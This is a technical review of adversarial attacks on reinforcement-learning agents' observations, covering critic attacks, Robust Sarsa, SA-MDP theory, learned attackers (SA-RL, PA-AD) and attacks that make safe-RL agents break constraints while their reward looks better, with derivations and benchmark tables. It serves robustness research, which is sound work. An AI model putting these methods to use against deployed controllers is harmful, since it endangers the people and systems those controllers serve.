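$$L = \sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2$$

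The first sum makes the critic consistent with experience. The value of an action should equal the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the victim's next action, so the loss grows with the square of any difference. This critic is easier to learn than one in ordinary training because the victim's policy no longer changes.

The second sum makes the critic smooth. For each recorded action a_i, it penalises the largest difference between the critic's estimate for a_i and its estimate for any nearby action â. "Nearby" means, for example, within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty.

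The attack needs this smoothness because the recorded data contain only actions that the victim chose. A neural network's estimates for other actions can dip sharply where the true value does not, and an attacker who searches for the lowest Q tends to find these false dips. The penalty flattens them, so the gradient follows broader trends in Q. If λ is too large, though, the critic's output no longer varies with the action, and the gradient can't guide the attack.

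Finding the exact maximum over â is difficult, so Zhang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. They also start with a tiny neighbourhood around each action and enlarge it during training. The attacker then uses the trained critic in the corrected update. The attacker no longer needs the victim's original critic, but still needs the victim's weights to compute how the victim's action changes with the observation.

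### Changing the action as much as possible

Zhang and colleagues' second reply, the maximal action difference attack, does without a critic. The attacker looks for the allowed observation that changes the victim's action most. A PPO agent for continuous control draws its action from a normal distribution with mean π(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state, so the attacker maximises

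$$\left(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat{s})\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat{s})\right)$$

This is the squared distance between the two mean actions, with Σ⁻¹ giving more weight to action components that normally vary little. The distance has its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so its gradient there is also zero. The attacker adds random noise to each step to get the search started.

This one-step attack does not estimate reward. It is justified by Zhang and colleagues' upper limit on the gap between clean and attacked value. The limit grows with the largest shift in the victim's action probabilities, so a large loss requires a large shift, but it does not show the converse. For example, a robot may swing its arm in a very different direction under attack and still keep walking.

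### Results on undefended agents

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on three simulated robots trained with ordinary PPO. Hopper moves on one leg, Walker2d on two, and Humanoid has a full body and an input of 376 numbers. The attacks could change each normalised input by at most 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two. Each result is the average reward of one trained agent over 50 episodes.

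| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167.6 | 4619.5 | 5270.6 |
| Random noise | 2915.2 | 4480.0 | 5648.3 |
| Critic (minimising V) | 1799.0 | 4589.3 | 5494.7 |
| Maximal action difference | 1505.2 | 4469.1 | 1140.3 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779.4 | 913.7 | 1036.0 |
| Robust Sarsa and action difference combined | 733.8 | 926.8 | 884.1 |

Robust Sarsa removed at least three quarters of the reward on every robot. The critic attack did no more harm than random noise on Walker2d and had no clear effect on Humanoid, where the reward had a standard deviation of 1,074 even without an attack. It did reduce the reward on Hopper, so an attack with the wrong objective can still do damage. Since this version minimises V, the table gives little evidence of how well a critic attack works with a proper Q.

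The Walker2d results are the clearest evidence that estimating reward makes an attack stronger. An attack that changed the agent's action as much as possible had little effect, while Robust Sarsa removed 80 per cent of the agent's reward with the same perturbation budget. The agent was vulnerable, but only to action changes in the right direction. On Humanoid, the two attacks did similar damage, perhaps because a humanoid is hard to balance and falls after almost any large mistake.

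DDPG agents offer a fairer test of the critic attack because their training produces a Q. On Hopper, the critic attack reduced the reward from 3302 to 2504, and Robust Sarsa reduced it to 606. On Ant, a four-legged robot, using the victim's own critic was more effective. It reduced the reward from 1487 to 187, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 336. The critic attack was also slightly more effective on Reacher, a robot arm. Training a separate critic therefore helps with some victims and not others.

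In the task of balancing an inverted pendulum, three attacks used different critics against the same victim, with the same perturbation budget. The victim kept its perfect score of 1000 under the critic attack and under the attack using a Sarsa critic trained without the smoothness penalty. When the Sarsa critic was trained with the penalty, the attack reduced the score to 92. Testing only the first two attacks would have wrongly suggested that the policy was robust.

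The penalty had a similar effect on two of the PPO agents, lowering the reward under attack from 2757.0 to 779.4 on Hopper and from 2224.7 to 913.7 on Walker2d. It weakened the attack on Humanoid, where the unsmoothed critic reduced the reward to 716.4, lower than any result in the table above. Zhang and colleagues also trained critics with several values of λ and reported the most damaging one, so an attacker would need trial runs against the victim to match their figures.

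### How a critic's errors add up

A critic learns each value partly from its own estimate of the next one, so it passes errors backwards from step to step. Suppose that every update adds the same small error e. The estimate for the current step then contains its own error, the discounted error of the next step, and so on:

$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \cdots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which turns an error of 0.1 per update into an error of 10 in the value. Most of that error comes from steps far in the future, since the first ten steps contribute less than 1 and the first hundred about 6.3.

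The attacker only compares actions with each other, so errors in the estimated values can affect the attack only if they differ between actions. Suppose two actions have true values of 100 and 95, and the critic makes the error of 0.1 only for the second action and the states that follow it. The critic's estimate for the second action is then 105, so the attacker induces the first, which does less harm.

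Errors that are as often positive as negative partly cancel out. If they are independent along the path and have a standard deviation of 0.1, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. However, a neural network's errors are rarely independent, because they tend to be alike in similar states, and consecutive states are usually similar. The attack can also make the errors worse by pushing the victim into states it seldom visits on its own, where a critic trained on normal play has little data.

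Lowering the discount factor reduces the accumulated error but also reduces the weight given to delayed harm. At γ = 0.9, the same error of 0.1 adds up to only 1. But a crash with a 100-point penalty a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 points at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.003 at γ = 0.9.

### What an exact critic would estimate

Even an error-free Sarsa critic would estimate the clean value, because its training target contains a′, the action that the victim took when no one was attacking it. The estimate therefore rests on the assumption that the victim will see the true state from the next step on. The same assumption led the attacker in the four-action example to choose a2 over a3.

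If the attacker knows the victim's exact Q values without an attack and always chooses the observation that leads to the lowest expected Q in the true state, the attack cannot raise the victim's return. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which states that an agent does at least as well as before if, in every state, it switches to actions that its old Q values rate at least as highly as its old behaviour. The theorem also holds in reverse, so switching to actions rated no higher cannot improve the return. The attacker can always meet this condition, because it can show the true observation when every alternative would help the victim.

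Robust Sarsa estimates Q only once, so the resulting attack may still be far from the strongest one. The attacker could improve it by estimating Q again while the victim is under attack, choosing new perturbations using the new values, and repeating. With exact estimates and a finite number of states and possible observations, this process eventually reaches the strongest attack within the budget.

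Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also rely on clean values, in an attack designed to save computation. The attacker computes a single perturbation from a few early frames and adds it to every later frame. To choose the early frames, the attacker looks for those in which the Q values of the available actions vary most. In support of this rule, Xiao and colleagues calculate the loss from an attack at step m as

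$$\gamma^m\left[Q(s_m, a_m) - Q(s_m, \hat{a}_m)\right]$$

where a_m is the victim's normal action and â_m the one it takes under attack. This is correct for an attacker who perturbs one step and then stops, but the attack they propose perturbs every later frame. Their argument also assumes that a higher variance means a larger possible loss. Four actions worth 10, 10, 0 and 0 have a higher variance than four worth 11, 5.5, 5.5 and 0, yet the worst mistake costs 10 in the first case and 11 in the second.

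### Causing harm by raising reward

The attacks described so far try to lower the victim's reward, but reward does not always measure what the victim's owner cares about most. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a cost whenever it breaks a safety rule, and it must maximise its return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can make such an agent unsafe by trying to increase its reward.

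A robot that earns reward for running fast but must stay below a speed limit could earn more by breaking the limit. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more than the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. Every tempting policy violates the constraint, because no safe policy can earn more than the best safe one. If the victim follows the best safe policy, any attack that raises its return makes it unsafe. A less well-trained victim might be able to earn more without violating the constraint.

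The maximum-reward attacker chooses the observation

$$\tilde{s} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[Q_r(s, a)\right]$$

where Q_r is the critic's estimate of future reward. This is the corrected critic attack with the sign reversed, and it keeps the true state s inside Q in the same way. A maximum-cost attacker replaces Q_r with Q_c, an estimate of future cost. Both critics estimate clean values, although Liu and colleagues define the ideal attackers by the return and cost under continued attack.

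They tested the attacks on cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving its track. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a large circle but must stay inside a smaller safe area. The victims were trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adds a penalty for cost. The table gives averages over five training runs.

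| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, maximum-reward attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.86 | 625.12 | 0.16 | 184.08 | 184.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346.10 | 359.01 | 0.00 | 78.82 | 79.00 |
| Ant-Run | 703.11 | 714.37 | 1.30 | 120.68 | 65.56 |
| Car-Circle | 446.83 | 296.17 | 1.32 | 89.23 | 38.56 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.94 | 121.85 | 4.55 | 20.01 | 24.14 |
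| Ant-Circle | 186.71 | 232.42 | 4.47 | 80.59 | 67.43 |

In Car-Run, the attack raised the victim's reward by 11 per cent and its cost from almost nothing to 184. An operator monitoring only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual. In three tasks, the maximum-reward attack even caused clearly more cost than the attack designed to maximise cost.

The maximal action difference attack reduced reward but often failed to increase cost, probably because a robot that performs badly also stays away from danger. For example, a car tricked into driving slowly does not break the speed limit. Liu and colleagues tried to improve the attack by using it only in states where a critic predicted a high cost, but in Car-Run the cost still rose only to 3.7.

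The maximum-reward attack did not always increase reward, which fell by 34 per cent in Car-Circle and 83 per cent in Drone-Circle. The policy improvement theorem rules out any fall in the discounted return when the values of Q_r are exact, so losses this large suggest errors in the critic or in the search for the best observation. The attack still made both victims less safe, but an operator watching the reward would have noticed that something was wrong.

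## Treating the attack as a decision problem of its own, 2018 to 2021

A critic attack chooses each perturbation as if the attacker would stop afterwards. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers removed this assumption by training the attacker as a second reinforcement learning agent. The attacker applies perturbations over successive steps and learns from the rewards that follow, with the victim as part of its environment.

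### Steering the victim towards a new goal

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) steered DQN agents in Pong towards a goal chosen by the attacker, rather than just making them play badly. The goal was to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen with the ball. The attacker received a reward of 1 each time the ball landed there, wherever the opponent's paddle was, and 0 otherwise.

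Their attacker is a perturbation network, g, placed in front of the victim. It receives the victim's input x and outputs a perturbation, which a fixed layer shrinks to fit the budget. The victim then computes its action values Q from x + g(x) and takes the action with the highest value. Tretschk and colleagues treated the two networks as a single DQN and trained it for the attacker's reward, r_A, but froze the victim's weights so that only g could change. Training adjusts g to bring Q(x + g(x), a), the output for the action taken, closer to the target

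$$y = r_A + \gamma \max_{a'} Q\left(x' + g(x'), a'\right)$$

where x′ is the next input. The attacker perturbs x′ as well, so the target includes the effect of later perturbations.

The attacker needs the victim's weights to train g, because the gradient passes back through the victim to reach g. After training, g produces each perturbation in a single pass, without any search. The loss is stricter than the attack requires. It pushes the victim's outputs towards numerically correct values for a reward that the victim never learned to predict, although the attacker only needs the right action to have the highest output.

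Three of the eight victims were agents published by OpenAI and trained on 200 million frames. Tretschk and colleagues trained the other five on 80 million frames. Without the attack, the victims hit the centre by accident about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so. The Euclidean length of each perturbation was at most 2.8. Spread evenly over the 28,224 input numbers, that is about 0.017 per number, or four levels of brightness, which is visible but would hardly bother a human player.

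For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues built an attacker from two separate parts. A DQN trained for centre hits picked an action, and FGSM tried to induce it. FGSM succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of attempts against the five victims with less training, and there the two-part attacker did about as well as the perturbation network. Against OpenAI's victims, FGSM succeeded only 49 to 61 per cent of the time and the two-part attacker fell behind. (Its perturbations were a tenth of the size, because a search had found that this size induced the chosen action most often.)

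The failures probably weakened the two-part attacker in two ways. The victim did not take the action the DQN had picked, and the DQN's estimates were too optimistic because it had learned to play as if the game would carry out every action it picked, when half of its choices failed. The perturbation network trained with the victim in the loop, so its estimates already accounted for the actions it could not induce.

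### The optimal attack

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, called the earlier attacks first-order approximations of an optimal one. Those attacks rely on the victim's policy or values in the absence of an attack, and do not optimise over the whole path the victim will take under attack. Russo and Proutiere modelled the attacker's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard form of a reinforcement learning problem, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The attacker's state is the true state, its action is the false observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward.

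An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can solve the attack problem exactly if it is small. Otherwise, the attacker can learn by trial and error. Russo and Proutiere used DDPG because a false observation is a list of continuous numbers, which DDPG can output directly. They also found that if the victim always responds to the same observation with the same action, the attacker's value for a false observation depends only on the action it induces. An attacker who can watch the victim's actions can therefore train a critic on actions instead of observations, which is much easier when the observation is an image.

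They compared the learned attack with the critic attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, using a budget of 0.05. The table shows the average loss of discounted reward for the victim the attacker had trained on.

| Task | Victim's algorithm | Loss, critic attack | Loss, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| CartPole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
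| LunarLander | DDPG | none (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

The first figure for the learned attack is uncertain. Another of Russo and Proutiere's graphs shows 28.5 per cent, perhaps because it averages over three victims. In the other tasks, the attack did roughly as much damage to victims it had not encountered before, except in LunarLander, where the average loss fell to 11.8 per cent.

In Pong, the attacker had a much smaller problem. A program reduced each screen to four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle, and the attacker could change one of them by a single pixel, which gave it eight possible changes per frame. After 500 games of training, the attacker had pushed the victim's score close to the lowest possible. Because these perturbations move an object by a whole pixel, they would also survive conversion to an ordinary image, unlike many of the tiny pixel changes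 in other Atari experiments.

The critic attack did better in a small grid world of 6 by 6 squares. The victim loses 1 reward per step until it reaches either of two goal corners, and the attacker can shift the position the victim observes by one square. The optimal attack kept the victim from ever reaching a goal from 27 of the 34 starting squares, a version of the critic attack from 26, and a version of FGSM from 10. The critic attack ignores later perturbations, but with exact values and a simple world, this made it fail from only one more square than the optimal attack.

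### The attacker's equation

Zhang and colleagues worked out the theory in 2020 under the name state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. Their central step is to merge the fixed victim with the environment. When the attacker shows the observation ŝ in the true state s, the probability of reaching s′ next is

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

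Here p is the environment's transition rule. The victim picks each action a with the probability its policy assigns to a in the false observation ŝ, and the environment responds as usual from the true state s. The attacker can therefore treat the victim's choice of action as part of the randomness in what follows a false observation.

The attacker's expected reward for showing ŝ is the victim's expected reward, averaged over the same actions, with the sign reversed. To enforce the budget, the proof gives the attacker a penalty for any observation outside the allowed set B(s), large enough that the best attacker never chooses one. The result is an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy is the strongest attack on the victim. This leads back to the equation for attacked value from the start of this report, here written out in full with R for the victim's reward:

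$$V_{\text{att}}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V_{\text{att}}(s')\right]$$

To solve this equation, the attacker starts with any estimate of V_att, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next estimate. The four-action example from the start of this report provides a quick check. Suppose, for simplicity, that states B, C and D each give their whole value as a single reward and end the episode. In B, the attacker can leave the victim's reward at 10 or attack and reduce it to −20.

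| First estimate | Start state after one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every state | 0 (induce a1) | −16 (induce a3) |
| Clean values | 5.6 (induce a2) | −16 (induce a3) |

If the values start at zero, the first update accounts only for immediate reward, so it selects a1, which has the lowest. If they start at the clean values, the first update is the same as the critic attack and selects a2. In both cases, the first update also corrects the value of B to −20, so the second update gives 2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −16 for a3, and further updates change nothing. The critic attack is therefore one update of an equation that may need many, which gives Russo and Proutiere's phrase a precise meaning.

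The updates always converge to V_att. Suppose that two estimates differ by at most d in any state. For each false observation, the two calculations use the same rewards, so after discounting their results differ by at most γd. The lowest results in the two calculations therefore also differ by at most γd. Since the update leaves V_att unchanged, each update reduces an estimate's largest error in any state to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of its original size takes at most 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

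Treating the attack as an MDP also guarantees that an optimal attack exists, at least when the number of states is finite. A single deterministic rule is optimal from every starting state. This rule needs only the current true state as input if the victim is memoryless and the budget applies to each step separately.

An exact solution requires the environment's transition probabilities and a search through every allowed observation in every state. That is feasible for a small grid but not for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

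### Learning the attack by trial and error

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, replaced the exact solution with a neural network trained by PPO. Later researchers often call this attack SA-RL. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and draws a perturbation Δ at random from a distribution that it computes.
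2. The attacker adds Δ to s and moves the result to the nearest allowed observation. With the maximum norm, this means clipping each number to within ε of its true value.
3. The victim acts on this false observation, and the environment returns the victim's reward r and the next true state s′.
4. The attacker records s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO adjusts the attacker's network to make perturbations with above-average results more likely.

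The attacker records the perturbation as it was before clipping, so the clipping becomes one more part of the environment to learn about.

Unlike the perturbation network of Tretschk and colleagues, this method needs no gradients from the victim or other access to its internals. Training the attacker does require the victim or an exact copy of it, as well as the true state and the victim's reward at every step. An attacker with a stolen copy of the victim could not train without a way to simulate the victim's task.

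Zhang and colleagues first demonstrated the idea in a grid world with one target, which gave a reward of 1, and several traps, which each gave a reward of -1. The attacker could shift the victim's observed position to a neighbouring square. They computed the victim's policy exactly, without a neural network. The victim reached the target easily when left alone, but repeatedly ran into a trap under attack. The failure therefore came from the policy's complete reliance on the observed position, not from the sensitivity of neural networks to small input changes.

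The reported return under attack is minus infinity, which must be undiscounted, because losing 1 on every step forever gives a discounted return of −10 at the γ = 0.9 used in training. Russo and Proutiere also reported minus infinity for their grid and labelled it undiscounted.

The main test used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with victims trained by ordinary PPO. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

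| Robot | Budget | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 489 | −660 |

Robust Sarsa, which uses a separately trained critic of clean value, mostly brought Ant and HalfCheetah to a halt. The learned attacker made them run backwards, so they lost reward with every step. Running backwards requires a long series of coordinated wrong actions, so one would expect it from an attacker that accounts for later perturbations. The advantage was smaller on Hopper and Walker2d, perhaps because these robots fall over easily and a fall ends the episode, so the attacker gains less from better planning.

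An attack called Snooping, which has similar access to the victim, trains an imitation of the victim from observed behaviour, computes one-step perturbations on the imitation and applies them to the real victim. It left the four robots with rewards between 1637 and 3668, far more than the learned attacker did. Learning from reward therefore more than made up for the missing gradients, at least on observations this small. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers and Ant's has 111, while the Atari input has 28,224.

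The comparison with Robust Sarsa somewhat favours the learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers per victim, with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the one that left the lowest reward, but for Robust Sarsa they chose from 30 critics. Picking the lowest of many noisy averages exaggerates an attack's strength, and the exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. If the reward varies by about 1,000 between episodes and all the attackers are equally good, the lowest of 150 averages will be about 370 points too low, compared with about 290 for the lowest of 30. That difference of about 80 points is too small to explain the gaps of more than 1,100 on Ant and HalfCheetah.

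Zhang and colleagues compared the learned attacker with Robust Sarsa on 28 agents, including some trained to resist attacks or equipped with memory. Robust Sarsa left five of the 28 with less reward than the learned attacker did. For one version of Walker2d, Robust Sarsa reduced the reward to 3239, while the best learned attacker reduced it to 3663. Most of the five differences are small enough to be chance, but an optimal attacker would not do worse than another method with the same budget and information. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the best attack.

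### Harm that arrives late

The theory covers delayed harm, but how much weight the attacker gives it depends on the discount factor γ. A loss of 20 that arrives 50 steps later counts as about 0.10 at γ = 0.9 and about 12.1 at γ = 0.99. Given a choice between an immediate loss of 1 and a later crash that causes a loss of 20, the attacker prefers the crash only if it is at most 28 steps away at γ = 0.9, or at most 298 steps away at γ = 0.99.

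The attacker can use a different discount factor, γ, from the victim's. The robot results above are undiscounted totals over whole episodes, so an attacker trained with a low γ would be optimizing a different objective from the one used to evaluate it. A higher γ brings the training objective closer to the undiscounted total but makes learning harder, because each estimate then depends on many more future steps, all affected by chance.

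The upper limit that Zhang and colleagues derived in 2020 for the gap between clean and attacked value also depends on γ. It equals αδ, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and δ is the largest shift that an allowed perturbation can cause in the victim's action probabilities. At γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max, but the gap can never exceed 200 times R_max. The limit is therefore uninformative when δ is above about 0.01, which includes perturbations that change the victim's choice only once in fifty steps.

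The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the attacker can interfere at many steps, and each wrong action can affect many later ones. An invented task shows how such damage can occur. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs and loses 1 per step for ever after it crashes. Without an attack it never crashes, and at γ = 0.99 its value is 100. If the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of causing a crash at each step, the value falls to about −0.5. The formula gives a maximum loss of 198, roughly twice the actual loss.

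The published constant is slightly too small. At γ = 0.9, a crash probability of 0.1 per cent reduces the same machine's expected return by 0.198, which exceeds the formula's limit of 0.182. The first term in the proof lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With that factor, the constant is 2/(1 − γ)² times R_max, or 200 times R_max at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 times at γ = 0.99, and the error hardly matters over long horizons.

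Russo and Proutiere had already proved a limit without this problem:

$$\max_s \left|V(s) - V_{\text{att}}(s)\right| \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}\left(R_{\max} + \gamma V_{\max}\right)$$

V_max is the largest clean value, ignoring sign. When V_max is at its maximum, this formula agrees with the corrected constant. It is more useful for a victim that collects little reward. If V_max is ten times R_max and γ is 0.99, the multiplier of δ falls to 2,180 times R_max, and the limit remains informative for shifts up to 5 per cent. Neither formula predicts the effect of a particular attack, since both assume the worst possible environment.

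### Rare rewards and unreliable training

A learned attacker can identify harmful perturbations only from the drops in reward they cause, so it learns nothing from most attempts if the victim's reward rarely changes. Suppose a machine fails only after ten particular wrong actions in a row, and an untrained attacker induces each one with probability one quarter. The first failure would take about a million attempts on average, and until then the attacker would have no way to tell which perturbations work better than others.

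The published experiments were easier for the attacker than tasks with very rare rewards. The simulated robots earn reward for their speed at every step, so the attacker gets immediate feedback when one slows down. Pong's rewards are rarer, but the victim's normal play produced some of them. In Tretschk and colleagues' experiments, the victims hit the centre about once every 400 frames before the attacker was trained, so the attacker had some successes to learn from. A goal that the victim never reaches by accident would have been a harder test. Russo and Proutiere's attacker also received a reward only when a player won a point, but it had just eight possible changes to try. None of these experiments varied only the frequency of rewards, so they do not show how quickly learned attacks weaken as rewards become rarer.

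An attacker can replace a rare reward with a more frequent one. Russo and Proutiere point out that the attacker's reward may be any function of the true state and the victim's action. For example, the attacker could earn reward when the victim approaches a dangerous state or when a control system wastes energy. This brings back a weakness of the critical-point attack, which requires someone to know in advance what counts as dangerous.

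Gradients can also speed up the search. When Russo and Proutiere's attacker knew the victim's policy, they sometimes replaced its random exploration with perturbations that pushed the victim towards its least preferred action, and did so most strongly where the victim's action gap was large. In MountainCar, where a score of −200 means that the car never reached the top, the victim's score fell from its normal −103.4 to −163.2 with random exploration and −173.6 with guided exploration. The perturbations were only suggestions for the attacker to try, so a misleading one weakened the attack less than it would have weakened an attack that relied on gradients alone.

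Even these strong attackers were unreliable from one episode to the next. The car's best score under the attack trained with random exploration was −81, about the same as its best score without an attack. Tretschk and colleagues found more variation between trained attackers when they allowed larger perturbations. Allowing larger perturbations only adds options, so it cannot make the optimal attack weaker, and they suspected that training had become unstable. A failed attack may therefore reflect a bad training run rather than a robust victim, which is one reason to train a hundred attackers and report only the strongest.

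### A critic for attacked value

Every learned attacker that uses PPO or DDPG trains a critic of attacked value along with its perturbation network. It is also possible to train the critic alone. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, did this for an attacker who alters the victim's actions, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, and leaves its observations untouched. The critic's training target is

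$$R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta)\right]$$

where δ is now the change to the victim's next action a′. A Sarsa critic would use the value of a′ itself. The minimum replaces it with the worst action within reach, so the estimate assumes that the attack continues. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the values under the strongest attack, by the same argument as for the attacker's equation. At each step, the attacker searches for the change that gives the lowest Q_adv, without a perturbation network.

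To compare the two critics fairly, Nie and colleagues trained both a clean-value critic and an attacked-value critic for each fully trained victim, then used each critic to attack that victim. The table includes only victims trained in the ordinary way, with either PPO or TD3, a refinement of DDPG.

| Victim | No attack | Clean-value critic | Attacked-value critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 2964 | 540 | −114 |
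| Walker2d, PPO | 4324 | 2511 | 1319 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3180 | 1551 | 1473 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5548 | 3435 | 719 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3953 | 1938 | 740 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3155 | 1110 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9745 | 5984 | 2941 |

The attacked-value critic did more damage in every row and in all of the paper's tests on victims trained to resist attacks, although the difference for Hopper with PPO is within the margin of error. This comparison is cleaner evidence that attacked value matters than the one between SA-RL and Robust Sarsa, which differ in many other ways.

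The same idea should carry over to observations. The attack would use the critic to find the allowed false observation that leads the victim to the action with the lowest value in the true state. This search is harder because it has to go through the victim's network for every recorded step, and because a small change to an observation can cause a large change in the action, while a direct change to the action is limited to ε.

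Errors in the estimated attacked value could also build up in either direction. The minimum tends to select actions whose values the critic underestimates, which makes the estimate too low, and each update passes that error to earlier states. An incomplete search misses the worst perturbation and makes the estimate too high. A Sarsa critic avoids both problems during training because its target contains no minimum, but it estimates the clean value.

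## Learning attacks on agents that see images, 2021 to 2025

SA-RL, the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues, learned by trial and error to make a simulated ant run backwards, without using the victim's gradients. The same method achieves almost nothing against agents that play Atari games, because there the attacker has to produce a whole image as the false observation. Several groups have since made the problem smaller, usually by having one part of the attacker choose what the victim should do and another part find the pixel changes that make the victim do it.

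### Thousands of pixels and eighteen actions

SA-RL's network has one output for each number in the observation, so it needs 11 outputs for Hopper and 111 for Ant. In the Atari experiments of Sun and colleagues, it needs 28,224 at the usual image size, although the agent it attacks chooses among at most 18 actions. Qiaoben and colleagues say an Atari state contains more than 6,000 numbers, and they consider learning a mapping of that size intractable in general.

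The attacker also has trouble getting started, because an untrained attacker perturbs at random, and random changes to a large input mostly cancel out. In a rough model where the victim's output is a weighted sum of n inputs with equally sized weights, FGSM shifts the output by n times the effect of one input, while random signs typically shift it by only √n times that effect. Random perturbations are weaker than FGSM by a factor of √n, which is about 3 for Hopper, 11 for Ant and 168 for an Atari game. If they never change the victim's action, the attacker gets as little feedback as it would in a task with very rare rewards.

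### A director and an actor

Giving the victim a false observation has the same effect as changing its policy in that state, so the attacker can first search for a harmful policy change and then for pixel changes that cause it. Sun and colleagues used this idea in an attack called Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD).

The director is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning. It receives the true state and outputs a direction d, with one number between −1 and 1 for each action. The numbers sum to zero because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. The actor is a search procedure with nothing to learn. Among the allowed observations, it looks for the one that moves the victim's action probabilities furthest in the director's direction:

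$$\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \left\|\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right\| \quad \text{with } \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s) \text{ parallel to } d$$

For example, suppose a car brakes with probability 0.2, holds its speed with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.1. The director outputs (−1, 0, 1), which means less braking and more acceleration. One allowed observation changes the probabilities to 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15, and another changes them to 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25. Both changes are in the requested direction, and the actor picks the second because it is larger.

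Like SA-RL, the director learns from the victim's reward with its sign reversed, so it also estimates attacked value. The actor takes part in the training, so these estimates reflect anything it fails to achieve.

A DQN victim always takes its highest-rated action, so the director chooses a target action and the actor tries to make the victim rate it above the others by as wide a margin as possible. For robots, the director outputs a target for the motors, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as the budget allows. In Ant, this reduces the director's output from 111 numbers to eight.

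### Why the furthest push is enough

The director chooses only the direction in which to move the victim's policy, and the change is always as large as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that the best attack never requires a smaller change. Among the policies that the attacker can induce within the budget, a policy lies on the outermost boundary if the attacker cannot move the victim any further from its normal policy in the same direction. This boundary always contains a strongest attack.

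The reason is easiest to see when the attacker changes the victim's behaviour in one state, s. Let α measure how far the attacker pushes the probabilities there along a fixed direction. Let A be the expected discounted reward from s until the victim next returns to s, and B the expected discount that applies by then. The victim chooses an action in s only once per round trip, so A and B are both linear in α. The value of s satisfies

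$$V(s) = A(\alpha) + B(\alpha)\,V(s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(s) = \frac{A(\alpha)}{1 - B(\alpha)}$$

A ratio of two linear functions only rises, only falls or stays constant, as long as its denominator does not reach zero. The values of all other states move the same way, since α affects them only through V(s). So if a small push lowers the victim's return, a larger push in the same direction lowers it further, and if a small push raises the return, the attacker should not push that way. Sun and colleagues reach the boundary by applying this argument to one state after another.

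In some states, the attacker's best choice is not to change the observation. The exact actor also allows this, because the director can choose a direction that no allowed observation produces, and the actor must then leave the observation unchanged.

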